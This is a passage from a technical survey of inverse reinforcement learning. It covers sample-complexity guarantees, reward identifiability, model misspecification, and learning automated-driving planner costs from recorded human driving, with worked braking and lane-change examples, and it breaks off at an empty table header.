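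CATY-IRL checks candidate rewards but does not search for them. With 15 features and separate weights for each of ten steps, a reward has 150 weights, and trying every combination on even a coarse grid would be impossible. The algorithm is more useful when engineers or another IRL method have already proposed a short list of rewards.

The 2025 extension by Lazzati and colleagues adapts CATY-IRL to imperfect experts without changing its rates. It also presents a version that learns from existing recordings without exploring, which matters for automated driving because exploratory manoeuvres could hurt people. That version works only when the states and actions can be listed in a finite table. It needs more data as the number of states grows, and more still when some relevant states and actions rarely appear in the recordings. Lazzati and colleagues leave an efficient offline algorithm for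 linear MDPs to future work.

### A linear program with a matrix of waves

Linear programming can find a reward instead of only testing one. Ng and Russell's linear program imposed its conditions at a sample of states and gave no guarantee about the others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) provides such a guarantee for problems with a finite set of actions and a state that is a single number between −1 and 1.

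They describe the transitions with an infinite list of basis functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency. The functions are orthonormal, which means that the square of each one integrates to 1 and the product of any two different ones integrates to 0. The probability density of the next state after action a is

P_a(s'|s) = Σ φ_i(s') Z_ij φ_j(s), summed over all i and j.

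The infinite matrix Z takes the place of the usual table of transition probabilities, and multiplying two such matrices gives the effect of two steps in a row. If the transitions are smooth, the entries for high-frequency waves are small, so the algorithm keeps only the first k rows and columns. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For each action, it draws n random states, simulates one transition from each, and averages the products φ_i(s')φ_j(s). Twice this average estimates Z_ij, because a uniform distribution over an interval of length 2 has density ½.
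2. It combines the matrices into F_a = Σ γ^t Z_E^t (Z_E − Z_a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where Z_E is the matrix for the expert's action. For a reward with coefficients w, the number w·F_aφ(s) is proportional to the advantage of the expert's action over action a in state s.
3. It places a grid over the interval so that every state is within a distance c of a grid point. It then finds the smallest coefficients, measured by the sum of their absolute values, for which w·F_aφ(s) is at least 1 at every grid point and for every alternative action.

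There is a limit on how steeply the advantage can change, so if it is at least 1 at each grid point and the points are close enough together, it cannot fall below zero between them.

The difficulty of a problem depends on its margin β, the amount by which some reward with coefficients of total size 1 makes the expert's action better than every alternative in every state. If ρ is the limit on the slope, the number of simulated transitions needed grows as

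k² log(k/δ) / (β − cρ)².

The linear program is small, with k variables and about 2/c constraints for each alternative action. In tests on a randomly generated problem with polynomial transitions, the failure probability fell as n/k² increased, which matches the formula.

The assumptions are restrictive. The learner knows the expert's policy in every state, so Lazzati and colleagues' lower bound does not apply, and it can start a simulator anywhere. For simplicity, Dexter and colleagues also label the expert's choice as the same action in every state. In a finite state space, this only renames the actions. In a continuous one, it can introduce jumps in the transition density, which a sum of smooth waves represents poorly. For example, if a driver holds her speed when the gap is above 40 metres and brakes below it, the transition density for the relabelled action jumps at 40 metres.

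The theorem also requires the absolute values in each row of Z to sum to less than 1/(2γ). If an orthonormal basis includes a constant function, one row sums to 1 because probabilities integrate to 1. The condition can then hold only for γ below ½, which makes a reward four steps away count less than a sixteenth as much as one now. The published test used γ = 0.7 and a row limit of 1.45, well outside the condition, and its results still followed the predicted pattern. The requirement may be stricter than the method needs, but the theorem does not cover far-sighted experts.

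With several state variables, the basis consists of products of one-dimensional functions. Ten functions for each of the ten quantities in the three-car model give 10¹⁰ basis functions, so the k² in the formula becomes 10²⁰. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dexter and colleagues think this growth is probably unavoidable in general. But they prove that if the state splits into small parts that move independently of one another, computing time grows only linearly with the number of parts, though still exponentially with the size of the largest part. This result does not apply to cars whose drivers react to each other, because the cars do not move independently.

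### Random constraints and continuous actions

In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) allow continuous actions and replace the known policy with recorded trajectories. They use costs instead of rewards and start by formulating the forward problem as a linear program.

That program chooses an occupancy measure instead of a policy. The expected total cost is linear in the occupancy measure, and a set of linear equations ensures that the visits to each state are consistent with the transitions. Every linear program has a dual, which here searches for the largest function u that satisfies

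c(s,a) − u(s) + γE[u(s')] ≥ 0 for every state and action.

This is the inequality from Wang and colleagues' polynomial method, written in terms of costs. When u is the lowest expected future cost, the left-hand side is the extra cost of taking action a instead of the best action. The expert is optimal exactly when some u makes this extra cost non-negative everywhere and zero on average over her occupancy measure. Computing this average requires only her trajectories, not a formula for her policy.

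A constant cost makes the extra cost zero everywhere, so Kamoutsi and colleagues exclude constant costs by requiring the extra cost to integrate to 1 over all states and actions. This requirement does not exclude potential shaping, because shaping changes c and u together and leaves the extra cost the same.

To make the problem finite, they write c as a weighted sum of known functions and u as another, and limit the size of the weights. They allow both conditions to fail by up to ε and minimise ε. They impose the inequality only at N randomly drawn pairs of a state and an action. If a solution satisfies both conditions everywhere to within ε, the expert's total cost is within

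ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

of the best possible. This is the same quantity as Lazzati and colleagues' score, written with costs. The factor is 11 for γ = 0.9 and 101 for γ = 0.99, so a far-sighted expert requires a much smaller ε. A large minimum value of ε is also a useful warning that the chosen functions cannot explain the behaviour.

Kamoutsi and colleagues avoid the lower bound for the feasible set because they look for one nearly feasible cost rather than all of them. For a fixed limit on the weights, the number of expert trajectories they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of cost functions and to 1/((1−γ)²ε²). It does not depend directly on the state's dimension.

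The number of random constraints grows as (1/ε)^D, where D is the total number of state and action variables, because the samples have to land close to every place where the inequality might fail. The three-car model with two continuous controls has D = 12, so halving ε multiplies the number of constraints by 4,096. The expert does not have to drive for longer, but the linear program becomes enormous. If the transitions are unknown, each constraint also needs its own simulated transitions. Kamoutsi and colleagues recommend the method for small and medium-sized problems, and suggest that drawing the constraints from states the expert visits might scale better.

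Their experiment had one state variable and one action. The next state was −1.5 times the current state plus the action and random noise, and the true cost was the sum of the squares of the state and action. The learner used nine cost functions and three value functions, and the researchers repeated each test 1,000 times. The learned cost met the required accuracy more often as N grew, with far fewer samples than the theorem requires. When the learner had to estimate the transitions from samples, it needed many more constraints for the same reliability.

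### Faster rates for experts who vary their choices

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many demonstrations a learner needs under the maximum-entropy model when the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Their results apply to both finite and continuous spaces.

A learner can fit the weights by maximum likelihood or by min-max IRL, the problem from which GAIL starts. Min-max IRL chooses the weights that minimise

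J*(w) − (average total reward of the demonstrations under w),

where J*(w) is now the best possible total of reward plus the entropy bonus.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the likelihood and min-max methods agree when the learner has unlimited data. With a finite number of demonstrations, they also agree if every action has only one possible outcome, but otherwise they can differ because of luck. In the level-crossing example, the short cut has an expected reward of −5.5 and is chosen with probability 18%, and the soft value at the start is about −3.80. If a driver takes the short cut and finds the crossing open, her reward is −1. The likelihood method assigns her choice a loss of −log 0.18 ≈ 1.70. The min-max loss is −3.80 + 1 = −2.80, which includes 4.5 units of good luck. If the crossing had been closed, the min-max loss would have been 6.20. The two min-max losses average 1.70,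 the same as the likelihood loss, so the luck cancels only over many trips.

In return, min-max IRL has a computational advantage because its loss is convex in the weights even when outcomes are random, while the likelihood loss generally isn't. No one yet knows whether any method for random outcomes can be tractable while using as little data as possible.

The main theorem is about min-max IRL with n demonstrations. Once n is large enough, the squared error in the weights is, with high probability, at most of order

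d_eff log(1/δ)/n,

plus a term that shrinks as 1/n². The effective dimension, d_eff, depends on how much the expert's feature totals vary compared with the curvature of the loss. If outcomes are certain and the model is correct, it equals αd, where α sets the amount of randomness in the expert's choices. In that case no estimator can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem gives less weight to errors that barely affect behaviour. The relative entropy between the expert's distribution over trajectories and the learner's also falls as 1/n, down to the lowest level that the chosen features allow. Earlier guarantees for the excess loss fell only as 1/√n.

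The two-route example, in which a 90/10 split gave a weight of −1.10 per minute, illustrates these rates. The curvature of the loss is the variance of the travel time, which is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 because the routes differ by two minutes. The standard error of the weight is therefore about 1/√(100 × 0.36) ≈ 0.17 with 100 recorded trips and 0.08 with 400. Halving the error in the weight takes four times as many trips because the squared error falls as 1/n. The expected relative entropy itself falls as 1/n, from 0.005 with 100 trips to 0.00125 with 400, so halving it takes only twice as many.

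The weight is harder to estimate when drivers are more consistent. If 99% took the shorter route, the weight would be −2.30 and the standard error after 100 trips would be 0.50. This is why the theorem requires every change in the weights to change behaviour, and why the minimum n increases as the curvature approaches zero.

The theorem does not require the demonstrations to cover the whole state space. If the expert does not follow the model exactly, the learner still approaches the best weights available. But the learner must have access to the MDP and solve the soft forward problem to evaluate J*(w), so the theorem bounds the number of demonstrations needed but not the computation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report no experiments. They point out that behaviour cloning has the same 1/n rate when the logarithm of the expert's policy has a linear form in d features. On this measure, IRL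 needs fewer demonstrations only when the reward is simpler to describe than the policy.

Recorded motorway driving does not fully satisfy any of these four sets of assumptions. A human driver's policy is unknown in most states, researchers can't explore freely on a public road, and models of traffic are only approximate.

| | Lazzati and colleagues | Dexter and colleagues | Kamoutsi and colleagues | Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour |
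|---|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions | Large or continuous state space | One continuous state variable in the main theorem; finite actions | Continuous and bounded states and actions | Finite or continuous states and actions |
| Transitions | Linear in d known features; the learner explores | Smooth; the learner samples from any state | Change gradually with state and action; known or sampled from any pair | Available to the learner, of any form |
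| Expert | Optimal; recorded trajectories | Strictly optimal; policy known everywhere | Optimal; recorded trajectories | Recorded trajectories, compared with the best soft-optimal policy |
| Reward | Linear in the same d features | Sum of basis functions of the state | Weighted sum of known functions, with another for the value | Weighted sum of d features, with different weights giving different behaviour |
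| Result | Estimated score for any proposed reward | One reward | One cost | One set of weights |
| Growth with problem size | Polynomial in d and H, independent of the number of states | Exponential in state dimension unless the state splits into independent parts | Constraints exponential in state and action dimension; demonstrations depend on the number of cost functions | Demonstrations grow with the effective dimension; no general limit on computation |

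## Which reward is recovered and whether it holds in new situations

More demonstrations make an estimate of the reward more precise, but they cannot fully determine the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) examines what a learner would still not know after watching an expert forever, when it would know every transition probability and the probability of every action in every state. The expert follows the maximum causal entropy model, in which a parameter λ sets how random her choices are.

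### Any value function fits the behaviour

Cao and colleagues proved that the learner can pick any function v that gives each state a number, and there will be exactly one reward that produces the expert's policy and has v as its value function:

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

This is the Bellman equation solved for the reward, with Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Since the action probabilities sum to 1, the soft value of each state is v(s) and the resulting policy is π, for any choice of v.

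In the single-car motorway model, with 160,000 states and five actions, the reward consists of 800,000 numbers. The driver's policy supplies only four independent probabilities per state, or 640,000 in total. That leaves 160,000 numbers free, one for each state.

Setting v to zero gives R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), the reward of a driver who never thinks ahead and does only what she likes. Other choices of v describe drivers who accept unpleasant manoeuvres for the sake of what follows, but all of these drivers behave identically on this road.

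Skalse and Abate proved that this ambiguity is harmless when the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was learned, but removes any guarantee in a new environment. This matters to economists, who want to predict how people will respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data contain little evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Researchers estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate alternatives, so the accuracy of the simulations depends on which reward the researchers recovered.

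### Two rewards for one braking habit

Suppose a driver approaching a queue can brake early, which has a reward of 0 and never leads to a collision, or brake late. Late braking ends in a collision once in 1,000 times on a dry road and three times in 1,000 on a wet road. The episode ends there, so we can ignore discounting. We also set λ to 1. Two rewards explain her behaviour on the dry road equally well.

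| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for braking late | 3 | 1 |
| Reward for a collision | −2,000 | 0 |
| Value of braking late, dry road | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Brakes late on a dry road | 73% | 73% |
| Value of braking late, wet road | 3 − 6 = −3 | 1 |
| Brakes late on a wet road | 5% | 73% |

Reward A gives the driver a bonus for the time she saves by braking late and a large penalty for crashing. Reward B gives her a small bonus for braking late and no penalty for crashing. In the rain, a car that plans with reward A should brake early, while one that plans with reward B should still brake late.

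Reward B follows from reward A by the formula of Cao and colleagues. Raising the value of the collision state by 2,000 requires lowering the reward for late braking by 0.001 × 2,000 = 2. That deduction is correct only at the dry-road collision rate, and in the rain it should be 6. Potential shaping avoids this problem if the reward depends on the state the driver reaches, because the average adjustment then changes with the collision rate. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the adjustment stays fixed at the dry-road rate.

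### Changing the road or restricting the reward

Watching the same driver in the rain would separate the two explanations. Let x be her reward for braking late and c the cost of a collision. If she brakes late 73% of the time on the dry road and 5% of the time on the wet one, then

x − 0.001c = 1 and x − 0.003c = −3,

so c = 2,000 and x = 3.

Cao and colleagues generalised this argument. Two environments with the same reward give two versions of their formula, and equating them produces one linear equation for each state and action. The unknowns are the two value functions, with one number each per state. If the equations leave only a constant undetermined, the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing" and the reward is known up to a constant. The environments can differ in discount factor instead of transitions, since the discount factor also changes how much the future counts relative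 to the present. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the method fails when one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in exactly the same way, because observing both environments then cannot reveal the change.

The environments also have to differ enough. On a damp road, with 1.1 collisions per 1,000, reward A predicts late braking 69% of the time. An error of one percentage point in that figure would shift the inferred collision cost by nearly 500, compared with about 100 on the wet road.

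Observing a driver with a known deadline can replace observing her in another environment. Her choices on the last step depend only on the immediate reward and on whatever she receives at the end, which the learner must know. Her earlier choices then show how she values the future. Cao and colleagues proved that this can identify a reward that does not change over time, up to a constant, if her actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. When every action has only one possible outcome, it is enough that she can stay in her starting state, can reach every state within d steps, and has a horizon of at least d + 1. The learner has to see many complete trips because the driver's policy depends on the time remaining.

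Restricting the reward to a few features can make dry-road data enough to determine the collision penalty. Suppose that the driver cares only about time and collisions, that late braking saves six seconds, and that her choices between empty roads show that she values a second at 0.5. Late braking is then worth 3, so the collision penalty must be 2,000. This conclusion depends on the list of features being complete. If she also dislikes the jolt of late braking by 1, the true penalty is only 1,000, and the learner's estimate is twice that, with no sign of error in the data. AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards, which helped the disabled ant, carries the same kind of risk.

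### Averaging the compatible rewards

When neither new environments nor reliable restrictions are available, the learner must choose how to act even though many rewards may still fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they make this choice. Some use any reward that fits, which may not be the right one. Others minimise the worst possible loss over all the rewards that fit, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average loss. Because a policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, this requires planning only once, for the average reward, or centroid.

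The average depends on how the learner weights the candidates. The usual choice treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli proved that this can favour some expert policies over others before the learner has seen any data. They instead limit the size of the optimal values and of the differences in value between actions. Every policy then has an equally large set of compatible rewards, and the centroid has a simple formula:

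- For an optimal expert who always takes the same action in a state, it is 1 for her action and 0 for the others in every state she visits.
- For a maximum-entropy expert, it is log π(a|s).
- For the Bayesian IRL model, it is log π(a|s) minus the logarithm of her most likely action's probability.

The learner can estimate all three from recordings, without knowing the transition probabilities. If the optimal expert visits n states, and each appears in a trajectory with probability at least p, then log(n/δ)/p trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with probability 1 − δ. With 100 states, p = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 760 trajectories.

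The maximum-entropy centroid is also the reward with v = 0, up to scale, because positive and negative values of v are equally common in the set and cancel. In the braking example, rewards that favor collisions cancel rewards that penalize them just as strongly. The centroid therefore gives late braking the higher reward in any weather, without penalizing the extra collisions on the wet road.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. They planned with the centroids on a 10 × 10 grid after reversing the effects of the arrow actions and, in some cases, closing off parts of the grid. The resulting policies mostly replayed the expert's actions and resembled a policy built to match her state-action visits as closely as possible. This is a defensible choice for a learner with no other knowledge, and a planner can add new constraints to it. But it gives up most of a reward's advantage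 over a cloned policy.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

If a researcher can easily change the environment, as in a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions, it makes sense to choose conditions that resolve ambiguity about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing them from a fixed list. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known amount of randomness.

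The method first cycles through the list until it has a rough estimate of the weights. It then calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the weights. For the next demonstration, it selects the environment where that response is greatest along directions that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. In the braking example, raising c by 1,000 and x by 1 changes nothing on a dry road, so further dry-road recordings provide no information about that combination, and the method would select a wet road.

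Villin and colleagues proved that, after the warm-up, the worst loss over the listed environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate does not depend on the number of listed environments. An unlisted environment can have a further error that more demonstrations from the listed environments cannot remove, because none of those environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

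The researchers tested the method on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations and up to ten training environments, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The training environments all differed from each other by about the same amount in one test and by uneven amounts in the other.

| Method | Worst loss (×100), even differences | Worst loss (×100), uneven differences |
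|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Active choice helped most when the differences were uneven. In the bottom two rows, a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy. Variety in the training environments made IRL worthwhile here.

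In another test, with 100 small mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. The expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the cells she can reach are equally rewarding. The warm-up that the theory requires seems longer than necessary, since skipping it gave the best results. All the test problems were small enough to solve exactly, and the method has to solve a forward problem for every environment it uses, so its value for realistic driving is still unknown.

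### Separating goals from mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows how the expert turns her reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and must infer both R and p from it.

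Without further assumptions, any reward is consistent with the observed behaviour. A driver who follows the car ahead too closely may enjoy being close, or she may want to be safe and misjudge her stopping distance. She may even want to crash and consistently choose actions that prevent it. For any reward and any policy, some planner maps the reward to the policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Observing her on more roads does not help, because the same three explanations can account for her behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever a robot then does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the behaviour.

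Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Three useless pairs come close to that minimum:

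- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does.

A realistic account needs extra length to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes. Reversing the signs in that account describes a person who has the opposite goals and fails at all of them, and this description is hardly any longer. The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, and an artificial language could make the right answer short. But there is no reason to expect that of an ordinary language.

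Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that it cannot learn from observation alone. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they presumably share many of these assumptions.

### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

IRL methods avoid this problem by fixing the planner in advance, usually by assuming that it is optimal or makes random mistakes. No real driver fits such a model exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which departures are harmless. The maximum-entropy model still leads to a reward that ranks all policies correctly if the driver behaves as the model would predict for some other reward with the same ranking as the driver's true reward. A wrong value of λ is therefore harmless, since it only changes the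 scale of the inferred reward.

That analysis treated every change in ranking, however slight, as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error. To calculate the distance between two rewards, they remove differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, scale both rewards to the same length and compare the results. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so an error of 0.5 means the inferred reward is essentially unrelated to the true one.

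They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor removes any guarantee of an error below 0.5. Suppose that the learner assumes γ = 0.99 and the true value is 0.98. The learner cannot detect a shaping term of 0.99Φ(s') − Φ(s), which equals

[ 0.98Φ(s') − Φ(s) ] + 0.01Φ(s').

The part in brackets is harmless under the true discount factor, but the rest is a real bonus for reaching s'. If Φ is 100,000 in some state, the bonus for reaching it is 1,000, which can outweigh everything the driver cares about. Any error in the transition probabilities has a similar effect. A learner with the wrong collision rate can move reward between a collision and a safe outcome in a way that cancels out under its estimated rate but not under the true one.

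A small error in the observed policy can also reverse which action the recovered reward favors. If one driver brakes late 50.25% of the time and another does so 49.75% of the time, their recordings would look almost the same, but the first driver's reward slightly favors braking late and the second's slightly favors not doing so.

These results describe worst cases. A single pair of badly behaved rewards can break a guarantee, and the theorems about discounting and transitions depend on allowing rewards with very large shaping terms. In the braking example, once the value of late braking is fixed at 3, using a collision rate of 0.10% when the true rate is 0.11% gives a collision penalty of 2,000 instead of about 1,800, so the error in the penalty is in proportion to the error in the rate. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results,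 provided that the true reward remains among them. In their longer analysis from the same year, they also cite experiments in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors in the reward and a more accurate model reduced them.

### Better models, other feedback and caution

Psychology can supply some of the missing assumptions about rationality. People tend to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and many are more averse to risk than the standard models allow. Researchers have built IRL methods for both patterns. Others have tried to learn a person's biases from data before inferring her reward, but Skalse and Abate report that this met considerable practical difficulties.

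Asking people questions provides evidence that their actions do not. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, observe that a change in context often alters how much a feature matters without changing the underlying preference. For example, someone who wants a robot arm kept safe cares about its distance from a hot stove but not from a cold one. Their method shows a person two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects a particular feature. It uses the answers to learn how context should adjust that feature, then learns the reward from ordinary preference questions.

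In tests with simulated users on three robot-arm tasks, the method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as methods that learned the effect of context indirectly. With only five to ten questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. But the simulated users followed the same statistical model of choice that the learner assumed, so these results do not show what happens when that model is wrong. Twelve people also taught the method their own preferences in person. In driving, the same kind of question could establish that following distance matters more in the rain.

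The learner can also consider several possible rewards instead of choosing one. On the wet road, braking late is worth 3 less than braking early under reward A and 1 more under reward B, so braking early is the better choice whenever the probability of reward A is above 25%. QVIRL and other Bayesian methods calculate such probabilities from an assumed model of the expert. If that model is wrong, more demonstrations can make the learner increasingly certain of the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate therefore recommend examining learned rewards carefully before using them, and planning with methods that allow for errors in the reward.

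## Learning a motion planner's cost function from recorded driving

An automated car's motion planner decides how the car will move over the next few seconds. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, describe this as a constrained optimisation problem. The planner looks for the steering and acceleration that minimise a total cost, but the trajectory must obey the car's dynamics, keep its speed and controls within bounds, and avoid occupied space. IRL can learn the cost from human driving, while engineers usually write the constraints by hand.

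### Why tuning the weights by hand is slow

Many planners simplify the problem by generating a limited number of candidate trajectories. They discard candidates that violate a constraint and assign each remaining one a cost w·f, where f is the vector of its features and w is the vector of weights. They send the lowest-cost trajectory to the car's controllers, then repeat the process a fraction of a second later from the car's new position.

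Suppose the car ahead slows down and the planner has three candidate trajectories. One feature is peak jerk, the highest rate at which acceleration changes, which makes a ride feel abrupt. The other is the gap shortfall, which is how far the smallest gap to the car ahead falls below 40 metres, measured in tens of metres.

| Candidate | Smallest gap | Peak jerk (m/s³) | Gap shortfall | Cost with weights 1 and 0.4 | Cost with weights 1 and 2.5 |
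|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake firmly | 40 m | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Brake gently | 30 m | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Hold speed | 10 m | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 7.5 |

With a weight of 1 on jerk and 0.4 on the gap shortfall, the planner holds its speed and ends up 10 metres behind the other car. If an engineer raises the gap weight to 2.5 to prevent this, the planner brakes firmly. It brakes gently only if the gap weight is between 0.5 and 2, and another situation may require a different range. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that improving a planner in one area by hand often makes it worse elsewhere. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2013), in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, add that experts have to check each setting in simulation, on recordings and in field tests, and that the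 result typically doesn't generalise.

### Candidates in place of all trajectories

IRL sets the weights from recordings of a human driver. The maximum-entropy model gives each candidate τ the probability

P(τ) = exp(−w·f(τ)) / Σ exp(−w·f(τ')), where the sum runs over all the planner's candidates τ'.

This sum replaces the integral over every possible trajectory, and the planner has already generated the candidates and calculated their features. The gradient is again the difference between the model's average features and the human's, so the learner raises a feature's cost weight when the model's average for that feature is above the human's and lowers it when the average is below.

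Suppose the human braked gently. With a jerk weight of 1 and a gap weight of 0.4, the model gives firm braking a probability of 8%, gentle braking 41% and holding speed 50%. The model's average jerk is 0.66 and its average shortfall is 1.92, while both are 1 for the human. Changing each weight by half the difference lowers the jerk weight to 0.83 and raises the gap weight to 0.86. Gentle braking now has the lowest cost of the candidates, and its probability rises to 54%.

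As in the two-route example, fitting to a single recording would increase the weights without limit unless large weights were penalised, but varied behaviour gives them finite values. If the driver brakes firmly on 20% of similar occasions, brakes gently on 70% and holds her speed on 10%, the fitted weights are 1.48 and 1.71.

These values depend on which candidates the planner proposes. If it proposes two nearly identical versions of gentle braking, the weights that fit the same behaviour fall to 0.79 and 1.02. Importance sampling would correct for this, but it needs the sampling density, which a planner's search procedure may not supply. Instead, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, divide the space of feature values into bins and resample so that each bin contains roughly the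 same number of candidates. For cars crossing a roundabout freely, this reduced the mean distance between predicted and human trajectories from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. For cars merging in front of others, the distance did not improve, but the model gave the human trajectories a higher likelihood in both cases.

### When no candidate resembles the human's drive

Suppose the driver moves into the next lane at a steady speed, with a peak jerk of 0.5 and no gap shortfall, but the planner's three candidates all stay in lane. With weights of 1.48 and 1.71, the formula gives her trajectory a "probability" of about 8, because her low cost appears in the numerator but not in the sum in the denominator. Raising both weights increases this number without limit, so the learner is no longer fitting a real probability.

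One remedy is to replace the human's trajectory with the closest candidate. Phan-Minh and colleagues compared this with training on the human's own trajectory. In simulation, the planner trained on the closest candidates scored 0.840 for comfort and had a collision rate of 0.001, while the planner trained on the human's trajectories scored 0.553 and had a collision rate of 0.012. The researchers explain that the human's trajectory does not come from the same distribution as the candidates and is not available when the planner is driving.

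But matching the human's driving to the closest candidate can lead the learner to infer the wrong preference. Suppose a driver changes lanes at a steady speed to avoid following the car ahead at 10 metres. Her path stays within one lane's width of the candidate that holds speed, while the candidate that brakes gently ends up about 20 metres further back. The learner would therefore choose "hold speed" as her action and infer that she doesn't mind following at 10 metres.

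Researchers can leave out such cases. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed recordings with lane changes. In *Driving with Style* (2019), Rosbach, James and colleagues skipped moments when no candidate came close enough to the human's drive. The remaining data then contain no direct evidence about how to weigh the features in the missing manoeuvres.

A candidate trajectory can closely match the human one and still be less comfortable. Over six seconds, Phan-Minh and colleagues' closest candidates differed from the human trajectories by only about 0.3 metres, but scored 0.880 for comfort, compared with 0.962 for the humans. The learned planner scored 0.851, so about three quarters of its shortfall in comfort was already present in the closest candidates, and better weights could not have removed it.

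### Similarity to recorded drives

Most studies use open-loop tests. Researchers compare the planner's choice with the recording and then return the car to its recorded position, so a small steering error cannot grow into a large one.

Rosbach and colleagues, mainly at Volkswagen, tested a planner that uses a graphics processor to search many combinations of acceleration and steering. It keeps about 4,000 candidates in each planning cycle, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops. Seven of its 12 features describe the motion, such as acceleration, jerk and the difference from a target speed. The others include the distances to the lane centre and the kerb. The researchers recorded a prototype car on straight and curvy roads with no moving traffic and switched off its detection of other road users.

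Starting from random weights, IRL reduced the mean distance between the planner's choice and the human's drive by 73% on straight test roads and 43% on curvy ones. Starting from an expert's hand-tuned weights, it reduced the distance by 22% and 4%, respectively. The comparison with the expert is biased towards IRL, which learned separate weights for each type of road, while the expert had tuned one set for general driving. The expert also may not have been trying to minimise distance from a human's drive. A follow-up, *Driving Style Encoder* (2019), describes a way to adapt the reward to the situation.

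The candidates also depend on the weights, because this planner discards unpromising candidates during its search. The expert's weights produced candidates that were on average 7% closer to the human's drive than those from random weights. Rosbach and colleagues therefore suggest generating new candidates as the weights improve.

An earlier method, described by Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), doesn't need a large set of candidates. It learns an individual driver's style by optimising a smooth curve under the current weights and comparing its features with those of the driver's trajectory. It therefore uses the features of a single best trajectory in place of the model's average over all trajectories. In the three-candidate example with both weights equal to 1, gentle braking is already the best candidate, so the method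 would stop adjusting the weights if the driver braked gently. The full model would keep adjusting them because it still gives the other two candidates a combined probability of 42%.

Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on recordings of roundabouts. Their sampler proposes paths that avoid collisions, smooths them so that a car can follow them, and combines them with different speeds. When two cars approach the same point, it generates speeds for both yielding and going first. They used 80 trajectories of cars driving freely and 150 pairs of cars in merging traffic. The features were speed relative to the limit, acceleration along and across the road, and jerk. For merging, they added two measures of the distance to the other car. The table also includes Levine and Koltun's Laplace method and guided cost learning. Distances in the table are mean distances from the human trajectory,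 in metres.

| Method | Free driving, familiar place | Free driving, new place | Merging, familiar place | Merging, new place | Training time, free driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
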